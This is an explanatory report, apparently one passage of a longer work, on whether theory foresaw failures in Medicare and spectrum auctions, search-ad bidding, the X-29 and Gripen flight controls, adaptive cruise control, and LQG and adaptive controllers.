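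Economists disagree about how much patients suffered. Quantities fell by 9.3% for 12 kinds of device, according to *The Impact of Competitive Bidding in the Medicare Program* (2021), an NBER summary of *Getting the Price Right?* by Ding, Duggan and Starc (2021). The paper estimated that a 1% fall in what patients pay raises demand by about 0.27%, so lower prices should have increased use. This also points to suppliers as the reason it fell. Ding and colleagues found that the reductions were concentrated among patients for whom the equipment was less clinically appropriate, but Ji found that the patients who went without were no healthier than other users and more likely to be poor. A later study of oxygen use, reported by AJMC (2024), found lower spending but no effect on outcomes for patients with chronic lung disease.

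The economists correctly predicted a shortage but overestimated its size. A 2010 draft of the theoretical paper had predicted complete market failure, with every supplier bidding low and nobody signing a contract, as in the last row of the table. In practice, most patients still got their equipment. The model had many equilibria, ranging from substantial supply to none, and gave no way to tell which one suppliers would settle on. The draft relied on the no-supply equilibrium. The students came closer to that outcome than real suppliers did, so the experiments also exaggerated the shortage.

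This still counts as an anticipated failure, at least for the 91 areas that joined in 2013. The prediction was public and included a mechanism, and a shortage followed. The evidence that median pricing and withdrawals caused the shortage is good but indirect, since it relies partly on Ji's bidding model. Medicare had already expected very low bids, and in 2007 it introduced minimum bids to prevent what it called "irrational, infeasible" offers, but the theorists showed that such offers were a rational response to Medicare's own rules.

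### What Medicare changed

Ji calculated that paying the lowest losing bid would have cut prices by about 43% without causing a shortage, so a better auction could have achieved nearly all the savings. American Action Forum's *The 2024 Outlook for CMS’ Durable Medical Equipment Competitive Bidding Program* puts those savings at $3.1 billion between 2010 and 2015.

For its 2021 round, Medicare set prices at the highest winning bid instead of the median, so no winner would receive less than it asked for. Bidders also had to post a $50,000 bond, which they would forfeit if they bid at or below the median and then refused a contract. These changes addressed both of the economists' complaints. But they got little testing because Medicare awarded contracts only for back and knee braces, saying the other bids had not produced the expected savings.

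In late 2025 Medicare moved partway back toward the median rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the new rule sets the price of the main item in each category at the 75th percentile of the winning bids. About a quarter of winners could therefore receive less than they bid, compared with about half under the median rule. The trade association AAHomecare's *CMS Releases DMEPOS/Home Health Final Rule with Provisions to Restart CB Program* (2025) describes this as a move away from the clearing price.

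In 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed doubling the bond to $100,000 for items that suppliers deliver remotely, to deter "disingenuous bids". It updated its guidance on the bond after issuing the final rule. According to CMS's *How will RID CBPs be phased in?*, the next contracts, which cover products such as glucose monitors, insulin pumps and braces, should start no later than January 2028. *CMS Posts Round 2028 Bidder Licensure Guide* (Wolfson, 2026) reported that the agency was still publishing guidance for prospective bidders in mid-November 2026. The theory gives reason to expect a milder version of the old problem, because the bond discourages withdrawals, but nobody can yet check this against the new prices.

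### Advertising bids that never settled

Economists analysed another flawed auction only after its problems were visible. Overture, an early search-advertising company, let advertisers bid for places beside search results. The highest bidder got the top place, each advertiser paid their own bid for each click, and advertisers could change their bids at any time.

Suppose two advertisers each value a click at $1, the top place gets twice as many clicks as the second, and the minimum bid is 10 cents. They keep outbidding each other by a cent for the top place. At around 55 cents, it becomes more profitable to drop to 10 cents and take the second place. The advertiser on top then cuts its bid to 11 cents, and the bidding starts to rise again. No pair of bids is an equilibrium, because one advertiser always has a reason to change its bid.

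In 2007 Benjamin Edelman and Michael Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern in Overture's bids from June 2002 to June 2003, and estimated that the company might have earned more without it. By the time they published, Google had adopted a different rule, in which advertisers paid just enough to beat the next bid below theirs, and Overture had followed. Edelman and Ostrovsky's paper explained the pattern after the fact, but the necessary theory was already a century old when Overture opened its auction. The economist Francis Edgeworth had described similar cycles of price cuts and sudden increases in 1897.

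## What auction theory missed in spectrum sales

Medicare's designers had departed from standard auction theory. Several governments that sold radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry broadcasts and phone calls, instead took their rules from the theory or hired the people who had developed it. Some of these sales raised more money than expected, but others failed because of things the theory had left out.

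### Why honest bids are best in a second-price auction

The economist William Vickrey analysed the second-price auction in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth v to one bidder, and the highest bid from anyone else is w.

- If v is above w, an honest bid of v wins and earns v − w. A higher bid earns the same, because the bidder's own bid doesn't set the price, and a bid below w loses a profitable licence.
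- If v is below w, an honest bid loses and costs nothing. The bidder could win only by bidding above w, and would then pay more than the licence is worth.

Bidding honestly is therefore the best strategy whatever rivals bid. *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom 2021) explains that an ordinary ascending auction has the same outcome in Vickrey's model, because each bidder stays in until the price reaches v and the winner pays the price at which the last rival drops out. Vickrey also calculated that a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, brings in the same price on average, because bidders bid less than v.

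The model assumes that there are at least two bidders with independent values, and that they know what the licence is worth to them, make no deals with one another, and pay if they win.

### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand used second-price auctions when it began selling spectrum around 1990, and it set no reserve price, the minimum a winner must pay. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, reports that one winner bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, describe a university student in Otago who bid five dollars for a small-town television licence and got it for nothing because nobody else bid. Myers, who wrote a book on spectrum auctions, puts revenue at 85% below the forecast.

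This is consistent with Vickrey's theorem, which shows that bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them but doesn't guarantee a high price. The seller receives the second-highest bid, which is zero if there is only one bidder and no reserve price. Officials could have worked this out from the rules. A reserve price would have helped, but Klemperer thinks the winner would probably still have bid more than it had to pay, which is awkward for a government even when the auction is well designed.

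Australia's 1993 sale of satellite-television licences violated a different assumption, that winners will pay what they bid. The government required no deposit and set no penalty for default. Two bidders each submitted many bids for the same licences, then defaulted on the ones they no longer wanted. McAfee, in *Auction Design for the Real World*, lists winning bids of A$212 million and A$177 million that fell to final prices of A$117 million and A$77 million. The confusion delayed pay television by nearly a year.

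Like Medicare's suppliers, these bidders held options to back out after winning. Klemperer reports the same problem in later American spectrum auctions, where some winners defaulted after long delays even though the rules included upfront payments and penalties for withdrawing bids.

### Thousands of licences at once

In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction spectrum licences and gave it about a year to begin. The FCC had held hearings to choose the most deserving applicant, and then lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. It now had thousands of licences to sell, and a licence's value to a company often depended on which others it won. If the FCC sold them one at a time, a company planning a national network would have to bid for the Chicago licence without knowing what the New York one would cost.

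Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who were advising the telephone company Pacific Bell, proposed selling everything together, and Preston McAfee made a similar proposal. Milgrom took the idea from charity "silent auctions", in which guests write rising bids on a sheet beside each item. Some guests wait until the last few seconds, when rivals have no time to reply. The FCC's simultaneous ascending auction prevented this:

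1. In each round, bidders submit bids on as many individual licences as they are eligible for.
2. The FCC announces the highest bid on each licence and sets a higher minimum for the next round.
3. Under the activity rule, a company that bids for too few licences loses the right to bid for as many later.
4. Every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them.

A company that lost one licence could therefore switch to a similar one. According to Alexandrova and Northcott, seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected, and similar licences sold for similar prices.

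### Asking for fewer licences

The activity rule stopped bidders from waiting, but they could still keep prices low by asking for fewer licences than they wanted. Economists call this demand reduction. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) explains it with a model of two bidders and two identical licences. The price starts at zero and rises until the bidders together ask for only two licences. Each bidder values a second licence as highly as the first, and knows only that the other's value per licence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

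Take a bidder who values each licence at v and whose rival is asking for just one. The bidder can hold out for both, but the rival will not quit until the price reaches the rival's own value, V. The expected profit from holding out is

∫₀ᵛ 2(v − V)/100 dV = v²/100.

If the bidder settles for one licence immediately, the auction ends at a price of zero and the profit is v, which is never less than the expected profit from holding out. With v = 60, holding out earns 36 on average and settling earns 60. The rival can make the same calculation, so both settle at once and the seller gets nothing. In a sealed-bid version of this sale, honest bidding is also an equilibrium, but under the model's assumptions it is not one in the ascending version.

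Something similar seems to have happened in Austria in 2000. Klemperer reports that six firms competed for twelve identical blocks of spectrum, and each won two for little more than the reserve price. Before the sale, the largest firm, Telekom Austria, had said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks but would bid for a third if one of its rivals did.

Economists had described the incentive beforehand, at first for a different kind of auction. Kerry Back and Jaime Zender had studied collusion in sealed-bid sales at a single price by 1993, and a 1996 paper by Lawrence Ausubel and Peter Cramton contained the example above. Models of an auction like the FCC's, with separate licences and bidding in rounds, followed in 1999. Austria's low prices can therefore reasonably be called an anticipated failure, but the FCC chose its rules before anyone had worked out how the incentive applied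 to them.

### Messages in the last three digits

Bidders who want to divide up the licences still have to agree on who takes which. In an American auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, some of them used their bids to negotiate. Two companies, USWest and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. McLeod was also the highest bidder for Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000, until USWest bid $313,378 there, a figure ending in Rochester's market number. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than its earlier bid to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again anyway, USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's Iowa licences, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

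Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of retaliation, including 23 in which the final digits of bids contained market numbers. In 19 of the 37, the retaliating company soon won the licence it wanted. Only six of the 153 bidders used these tactics regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to large companies, the six paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34.

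The effect on revenue is harder to establish. Prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that companies had defended by retaliating. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that bidders retaliated where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices elsewhere. They also call their evidence of bidders' intentions circumstantial.

Theorists already knew that open bidding makes collusion easier, because a cartel can see a member cheating and punish it immediately. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie call this the usual view in *The Greatest Auction in History*, but add that organized conspiracy "was not anticipated to be a problem". The designers had discussed hiding bidders' identities to make retaliation harder. In its first auction the FCC published only identification numbers, but companies bid from booths and could easily identify one another.

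Auction theory had anticipated retaliation in general terms, but not bidders' use of a code. In the standard models, a bid is just an amount of money, with no spare digits to carry a message. The FCC later required bidders to choose from a list of fixed increments, which made such codes harder to use.

Bidders can also communicate through prices. In Germany in 1999, Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on five others. The rules required raises of at least 10%, and 18.18 plus 10% is almost exactly 20. A manager at its rival, T-Mobil, later said the company had interpreted this as an offer. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper blocks and left the others alone, and the auction closed after two rounds.

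### Too few bidders in Europe

Paul Klemperer, who advised the British government on its sale of third-generation (3G) mobile licences, argues that attracting bidders and preventing collusion matter far more than most of the subjects auction theorists had studied. Klemperer (2002), in *Using and Abusing Economic Theory*, compares what European countries earned in 2000 from very similar licences. The number of bidders differed too:

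| Country | Licences | Bidders | Revenue per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5 | 13 | €650 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 6 | €170 |
| Italy | 5 | 6 | €240 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 4 | €20 |

Britain had four existing operators and sold five licences, with a limit of one per bidder, so at least one had to go to a newcomer. Nine newcomers entered. The Netherlands copied the British rules although it had five operators for its five licences. In an ascending auction the strongest firms can always top a weaker rival's bid, so newcomers had little reason to spend money on entering. Only one newcomer, Versatel, entered, and it quit after a competitor, Telfort, threatened to sue it if it kept bidding.

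Switzerland had nine bidders a week before its auction. Some dropped out because they saw little chance against stronger rivals, and the government allowed others to bid jointly. The remaining four each bought a licence at the reserve price, so Switzerland earned about one-thirtieth as much per head as Britain and Germany.

Much of the best-known theory concerned a smaller effect. In 1982 Milgrom and Robert Weber showed that an ascending auction should raise more than a sealed-bid one when bidders' private information is correlated in a certain way. Klemperer cites calculations by John Riley and Huagang Li which suggest that this effect could explain why one country earned €640 per head and another €650. The effect is too small to explain a range from €20 to €650. Share prices fell during 2000, but Klemperer estimates that the licences were still worth at least €300 per head in all of these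 sales.

Four sales are too few to isolate the effect of entry. Britain also went first, before newcomers had learned how weak they were, and Klemperer is not a neutral judge of the British design. But the failure of the Dutch sale was anticipated. In an early draft of his paper, Klemperer predicted that very few newcomers would enter. He needed little more than a count of operators and licences to predict this, and the Dutch press quoted the draft before the auction.

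### Who earned the credit for 1994

Newspapers called the early American auctions a triumph for game theory. In *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), John McMillan, whom the FCC had hired as an adviser, presented the design as a case study in applying economic theory. Two years later, McAfee and McMillan wrote that the FCC had chosen its new format because theorists predicted it would make bidding more competitive and match licences to firms better.

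Alexandrova and Northcott think this gives theory too much credit, because its implications for auction design were often ambiguous. Open bidding reassures companies that they are not overestimating a licence's value, which should raise prices, but it also helps them collude. No model showed which effect was larger. Whether to allow bids on packages of licences depended on how much more the licences were worth together than separately, which nobody knew.

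No single model covered the whole auction. The available models typically assumed one item for sale, perfectly rational bidders and unlimited budgets, and theorists could not yet solve models that relaxed these assumptions. Telephone companies exploited the uncertainty by presenting the designs that suited them as the efficient ones.

Alexandrova and Northcott give more weight to laboratory work by Charles Plott's group at Caltech, which ran trial auctions with students on the FCC's own software. The experimenters told each student what the licences were worth to them, so they could check whether the right bidders won. In some trials, students kept bidding just to push up a rival's price, and did so more when they knew others were still active. Plott warned that even the click of a key could reveal that someone was still bidding. The effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and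 on details of the software, so the group had to test the design as a whole. It also hired students to look for ways to derail the auction.

The experiments also helped economists judge the real sale, as Francesco Guala explained in a 2005 book that Alexandrova and Northcott cite. Outsiders cannot see what a licence is worth to a company, but prices in the real auction moved much as they had in laboratory auctions that ended efficiently, which suggested that the real one was efficient too.

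The theorists' best reply is more modest than their claims in the 1990s. McAfee and colleagues write that theory was "a guide, not a destination", which economists used to identify the most important factors, not to prove that one design was best. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, agrees that theory needs support from experiments and practical judgment. In *Auction Research Evolving*, based on a December 2020 Nobel lecture, Milgrom adds that auctions take place in such varied settings that no one set of assumptions could describe them all, so a simplified model can be more useful than a detailed one.

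Theory helped shape the spectrum auction's design, even if no model covered the auction itself. Plott's group needed a design to test, and the FCC had already settled the main features by the time of the group's later experiments. The activity rule came from theorists who saw that bidders would otherwise wait for one another to bid. Even Alexandrova and Northcott accept that the design would not have been possible without modern auction theory.

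The theorists therefore deserve credit for the format, and the experimenters for showing that this version of it worked, but the auction's success is weak evidence for any particular model. Much the same theory was available when New Zealand gave a licence away, and Milgrom concedes that the literature in 1993 offered little useful guidance on the detailed choices. In 2000, six years after the first sale, he published a theorem showing that the format gives a nearly efficient result if bidders take prices as given and regard the licences as substitutes. USWest was not taking prices as given when it bid $313,378 for Waterloo, and many licences were worth more together than apart to a company building a national network.

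## Feedback limits and the gap between a controller's model and its machine

The same equations describe an aircraft's motion whatever its designers intend, whereas bidders can study an auction's rules and change their plans. Control engineers can measure a machine, write a model of it, and prove what a controller will do. Their results about what no controller can achieve have been more reliable than their proofs that a particular controller is stable, because those proofs left out delays and limits that real machines have.

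A feedback controller measures an error, corrects it and measures again. If the measurements arrive late, the corrections can do harm. Suppose a bather adjusts a shower tap every ten seconds, and the water takes slightly longer than that to reach the shower head. At each adjustment, the bather feels the setting before the current one. Let uₙ be the error in the current setting, in degrees, and k the correction the bather makes for each degree of error they feel. Then

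uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − k·uₙ₋₁.

Three bathers who all start 10 degrees too cold get different results:

| Correction per degree felt (k) | Error in the tap setting at successive adjustments |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10, −5, 0, 2.5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 1 | −10, 0, 10, 10, 0, −10 |
| 1.5 | −10, 5, 20, 12.5, −17.5, −36.25 |

The first bather's errors die away, the second's go on forever, and the third's grow until the tap hits its stop. The third loop is unstable. The loop settles for any k between 0 and 1, so the first bather has a stability margin, which is how far a controlled system can differ from its model before feedback makes it unstable. Here, the tap could be almost twice as sensitive as the first bather believes and the loop would still settle.

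A cautious bather can always turn the tap less, because the temperature stays steady when nobody touches it. But a broomstick balanced on a palm falls if the hand keeps still, so its controller has to react quickly.

### Bode's integral

In 1945 Hendrik Bode published a limit on feedback amplifiers that applies to many other feedback loops. It concerns the sensitivity S(ω), which is the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without, for a disturbance that oscillates at a frequency of ω radians per second. (One cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second.) A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the error, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. If the machine and the controller are both stable on their own,

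∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them, so reducing errors at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. Suppose a controller cuts errors to a tenth of their size at all frequencies from 0 to 1, which contributes −2.3 to the integral. If it spreads the offsetting amplification evenly between 1 and 5, it increases errors in that range by about 78%.

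Feedback can amplify a disturbance because corrections take time. When a disturbance changes slowly, the correction arrives nearly on time and cancels it. When the disturbance changes faster, the same delay takes up more of each cycle, and the correction pushes in the same direction as the disturbance.

The theorem assumes that the machine and controller respond in proportion to their inputs, that the complete loop is stable, and that its response to fast signals falls off more quickly than 1/ω. In this form it covers loops with one measurement and one control, regardless of how the controller was designed.

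An unstable machine makes the trade worse. If a small deviation grows as e^(pt) when nobody corrects it, the integral is no longer zero:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = πp.

With several such unstable motions, their values of p add up. Amplification must now outweigh improvement, and by more when the machine diverges faster.

The control engineer Gunter Stein built his lecture *Respect the Unstable* around these integrals (Stein, 1989; published as Stein, 2003). It compares a designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of any. Stein argued that no physical machine behaves exactly as designed at high frequencies, because structures bend, computers sample at fixed intervals, and hydraulic valves lag. This rules out spreading the dirt in a thin layer over an infinite range of high frequencies, which some theorists thought would make the limit harmless. Engineers can trust their model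 only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, and nearly all the amplification has to fit below it.

Stein used this to explain why short sticks are hard to balance. A stick of length L with its weight at the top has p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A person can control movements up to about two cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. If the sensitivity is constant over that range, it must be at least e^(πp/12.6), which is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.2 for a 30-centimetre one. Even a small slip of the hand would therefore matter with the shorter stick.

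### The X-29's missing margin

The X-29 was an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers wanted it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag. At subsonic speeds, the point where lift acts on a wing moves forward, which made the aircraft more unstable, and p, the growth rate of the instability, could reach 6 per second. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

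Several parts of the aircraft limited its bandwidth. The hydraulic actuators worked well up to about 70 radians per second and the airflow was predictable up to about 100, but the fuselage began to bend at around 40. The flight computers, which updated 80 times a second, had a similar limit.

The designers also wanted good suppression of slow disturbances, up to about 3 radians per second. Stein assumed a sensitivity that rises in proportion to frequency up to 3, stays at a constant peak M up to 40, and is 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

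40 ln M − 3 = 6π,

so M is about 1.73. If the aircraft had been stable, with everything else unchanged, M would have been only 1.08.

The American military required a phase margin of 45 degrees, so the loop had to tolerate an extra delay of one-eighth of a cycle at the frequency where its gain is 1. For the shape Stein assumed, that margin requires a peak of no more than 1.31, but the X-29's higher peak allowed a margin of only about 34 degrees. Meeting the standard would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had.

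Several teams had tried to design a controller that met the standard, but none succeeded. According to Stein, their design software had hidden the limit, and they accepted it only late in the project, after heated arguments. The aircraft flew under a special exemption, and the control loop's measured behaviour in flight closely matched what Stein had derived from the integral.

Stein's calculation is an explanation after the fact, and the aircraft did not crash. Bode's limit, like the proof that three computers cannot tolerate a Byzantine fault, still holds when the real machine is worse than the model. The calculation's weak point is the figure of 40, an engineer's judgment about one fuselage and one set of computers.

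### Two Gripen crashes

Bode's integral assumes that the controls can move as far and as fast as the controller asks. Suppose instead that a deviation x follows

dx/dt = px + u,

and the control u can never exceed U in either direction. Once x is larger than U/p, it keeps growing even with full opposite control. A controller can therefore stabilize such a machine only against disturbances below a certain size.

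A limit on how fast a control surface can move has a similar effect. A surface that swings by an angle A at frequency ω must reach a speed of Aω. If its top speed were 60 degrees per second, it could follow swings of 20 degrees at 3 radians per second, but only 1.5 degrees at 40. When a pilot's commands require more speed than the limit allows, the surface falls behind and adds delay to the loop. Stein simulated the X-29 with such a limit. Small commands produced a normal response, larger ones drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and a command slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

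The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed twice during development. The first prototype hit the runway while landing on 2 February 1989. *Okontrollerbar tippsvängning orsakade JAS-haveriet* (1989), in the industry newsletter Aerogrammet, reported the accident board's conclusion that the nose had pitched up and down in growing swings. The pilot had moved the stick more than the designers assumed, which used up the stability margin at the critical frequency. The manufacturers reached the same conclusion and added that the control software had delayed the pilot's commands until they were out of step with the aircraft's motion.

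Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) concluded that most severe cases blamed on pilot error come from an interaction with the aircraft that misleads the pilot. Like the bather, the pilot reacts sensibly to outdated information.

FV-Nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994), an air force magazine's account of a parliamentary inquiry, reports that Sweden's defence procurement agency had worried about the Gripen's control system for years and expressed its concern in increasingly sharp terms before the 1989 crash. The agency still predicted that the aircraft would largely meet its specification, and the government did not pass the concern on to parliament clearly. As the magazine reports it, the concern was that development of the system was going badly, which is too general to count as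 anticipating the crash.

The second crash happened on 8 August 1993, when a Gripen was performing over central Stockholm during a festival. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official accident report, describes how the pilot came out of a slow, steep left turn and the aircraft rolled past level. The corrections drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft's response fell further and further behind the stick. When the pilot pulled back to level off, the automatic stabilizer was also raising the nose, and the aircraft pitched up sharply. It was beyond control about two and a half seconds after the pilot began to leave the turn. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them minor.

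A test engineer had already found the weakness in a simulator while Saab was preparing that software for approval. The engineer noticed that the stability margin was low in one flight condition, made the simulated aircraft depart from controlled flight with a few full movements of the stick, and filed a report. A test pilot repeated the result, though less easily, and considered the margin sufficient. Someone closed the report by ticking "No action". A review group also discussed the finding and decided that such stick movements were not a good measure of how the aircraft would behave during precise flying tasks. The group called for further analysis and perhaps a formal problem report, but nobody wrote that report.

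Statens haverikommission thought it reasonable to assume that pilots would not normally fly that way. But Saab had also simulated landings in turbulence, and control became very difficult once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time moving at their maximum speed. The same data showed a growing tendency to oscillate. The board said these results should have prompted a deeper analysis of the engineer's finding.

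The simulator also made the aircraft look safer than it was. In one comparison, all three pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in real landings, two of them by more than two-thirds, because the cabin did not move, the view outside was crude and the stress was different. The aircraft that crashed was over 10% lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick moved further and more easily than the one used to approve the software. The cockpit had a warning for control surfaces moving at maximum speed, but its designers had delayed all warnings by one second to reduce false alarms, and this one reached the pilot after control was lost.

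Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* attributed the 1993 accident to a "known problem" with the flight controls. That description is fair, but only a few people knew about the problem, and they had judged it unlikely to matter. Stein had discussed the 1989 crash in the lecture, citing press reports that attributed it to the control software's behaviour when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. The general mechanism was therefore public almost four years before the 1993 crash, and a simulation of this aircraft had produced the loss of control. The 1993 crash comes close to being an anticipated failure, although the specific prediction was known only within the project, while the 1989 crash was explained only afterwards.

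American experts who advised the project told the board that no method could predict an aircraft's handling well enough to avoid surprises in flight tests. French officials said they searched for problems more systematically, by recording how pilots moved the controls in a simulator, replaying those movements by computer across the whole range of flight conditions, and changing the software wherever the aircraft reached a physical limit. Saab's later fix used the same principle, with new filters that FlightGlobal reported reduced the pilot's commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed.

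### Cars that amplify the car ahead

The clearest prediction in control theory with a known date concerns lines of vehicles. Suppose each car in a line follows the one ahead automatically, and the first car slows by 1 mph and then speeds up again. If each car's speed changes by 10% more than that of the car ahead, the tenth follower's speed changes by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 mph, and the thirtieth's by over 17 mph. A line is string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel back through it.

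In 1959, Robert Herman and colleagues at General Motors showed that drivers' reaction times could make a disturbance grow from car to car in ordinary traffic. Lloyd Peppard analysed this problem for automatically controlled vehicles in a 1974 paper, *String Stability of Relative-Motion PID Vehicle Control Systems*. In *String Stability of Interconnected Systems* (1996), Darbha Swaroop and Karl Hedrick gave a general definition of string stability and conditions that guarantee it.

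A common model of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, shows where the condition comes from. If s is the gap to the car ahead, v the car's own speed and w the speed of the car ahead, then

dv/dt = k₁(s − η − hv) + k₂(w − v).

Here η is the gap between the cars when they are standing still, and h is the target time gap. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its distance, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead.

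Suppose the car ahead speeds up and slows down smoothly at frequency ω. The gap changes at the rate w − v, so the size of the follower's speed change, divided by that of the car ahead, is

|G(ω)| = √(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / √((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁h)²ω²).

String stability requires this ratio never to exceed 1. Squaring both parts and cancelling leaves the condition

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

If the cars try to keep a fixed distance at every speed, the time gap h is zero and the condition fails for any choice of k₁ and k₂. A longer time gap or a stronger reaction to speed differences can satisfy the condition, but sensor delays make this harder.

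In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2020), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 cars from two manufacturers, recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving, and concluded that all seven were string unstable. Their example uses a time gap of 1.5 seconds with k₁ and k₂ both equal to 0.2, which makes the left side of the condition only 1.05. Even without a sensor delay, such a car would amplify by about 12% a speed change that repeats every 21 seconds.

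The finding relies mostly on fitted models. The manufacturers' software is secret, so Gunter and colleagues had each car follow a lead car through set speed changes. They then chose the values of k₁, k₂, h, η and a sensor delay that best reproduced the following car's measured speed, and checked the stability of the fitted equation. They acknowledge that one equation may not describe all seven cars equally well. Other researchers model the delay in the engine and brakes instead of the sensors, which changes the stability calculation.

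One common car model was also tested in a real line of cars, so that measurement does not depend on the fitted equation. Seven identical cars followed a leader that changed its speed by 6 mph. By the end of the line the change had grown to 25 mph, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off. This is equivalent to each car amplifying the change by about 23%, although the cars may not have amplified it equally.

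The theory therefore anticipated this failure by more than four decades, and the line of seven cars confirms the mechanism in one product. The prediction was conditional, since Peppard's mathematics did not imply that manufacturers would choose settings that amplify disturbances. They may have had good reasons, because a car that reacts firmly to every small change in speed is unpleasant to ride in. The test also does not show how much these cars worsen real traffic, where human-driven cars separate them. An earlier study of a luxury electric car also found it string unstable, but the study's simulations suggested that lines of up to 15 such cars could still reduce some disturbances. The 2018 results may not apply to newer software.

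### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

By the 1970s engineers had a standard way to calculate the controller that minimizes a chosen mixture of error and effort. If such a controller can measure the machine's whole state exactly, a loop with one control is guaranteed to stay stable even when the actuator's real strength is anywhere from just over half its modeled strength to many times greater.

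Real controllers usually have to estimate the state from a few noisy measurements. The standard design, called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG), combines the optimal controller with an optimal estimator. The combination is optimal and stable for the modelled machine. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, a short 1978 paper by John Doyle whose full abstract is "There are none," showed that adding the estimator removes the guaranteed margin for differences between the model and the real machine.

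Doyle proved this with an unstable machine described by two variables. The designer chooses a weight q for errors and an assumed strength σ for random disturbances. The theory then gives the controller a gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the estimator a gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the actuator is really m times as strong as the model says, the loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

and

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

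When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10. The two conditions then require m to lie between 0.92 and 1.01, so an actuator just over 1% stronger than expected makes the optimal controller unstable. Larger values of q and σ can make the range arbitrarily narrow.

The optimality theorem is still true, because it applies only to the modelled machine. Anyone who assumed that the simpler controller's margins carried over took false assurance from it. Doyle's example shows that a designer has to check the margins of each LQG controller, not that LQG controllers generally have poor margins.

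The next generation of design methods included the difference between model and machine in the calculation. H∞ design, for example, limits the largest amplification across all frequencies. Engineers still needed judgment, and Stein named both LQG and H∞ among the automated tools that can keep users from noticing a physical limit.

### Controllers that learned too much

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, which makes it attractive for machines that are hard to model in advance. Around 1980 several groups, including Kumpati Narendra, Yuan-Hao Lin and Lena Valavani, proved that such controllers were stable. The proofs did not require the machine's exact parameters, but they assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the complexity of its equations, and they left out persistent disturbances.

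Valavani then joined Charles Rohrs, Michael Athans and Stein in attacking those assumptions, first at a 1982 conference and then in a 1985 paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their best-known example is a machine that a designer might reasonably model as

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

where u is the control and y the output. The real machine also has a fast lag that the model omits. With simple feedback, u = −ky, the modelled machine is stable for every positive gain k. Including the lag changes the equation that decides stability to

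z³ + 31z² + 259z + 229 + 458k = 0,

whose solutions all die away only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k. The gain therefore has to stay below about 17.

A simplified adaptive rule shows why this matters. Suppose the controller increases its gain at a rate proportional to y², where y is the measured output. In the model, the output soon dies away and the gain stops rising. But if a small disturbance keeps the measured output from ever reaching zero, the gain keeps climbing, because y² is never negative. The modelled machine would remain stable as the gain rose, but the real one becomes unstable when the gain passes 17.

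Rohrs and his co-authors simulated the more elaborate published algorithms and found the same kind of drift. A sustained disturbance at any frequency could cause it, and so could a command that oscillated at about 16 radians per second, the frequency at which the real machine's response lags by half a cycle. They concluded that engineers could not use the algorithms with confidence on machines with unmodelled dynamics, which in practice all machines have.

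Karl Johan Åström replied in 1983 that Rohrs's examples depended partly on the signals used. A controller adapts reliably only if its inputs vary enough at frequencies where the model is accurate, and Rohrs's inputs either hardly varied or varied too fast. This helps a designer who can choose the inputs, though disturbances are still outside the designer's control.

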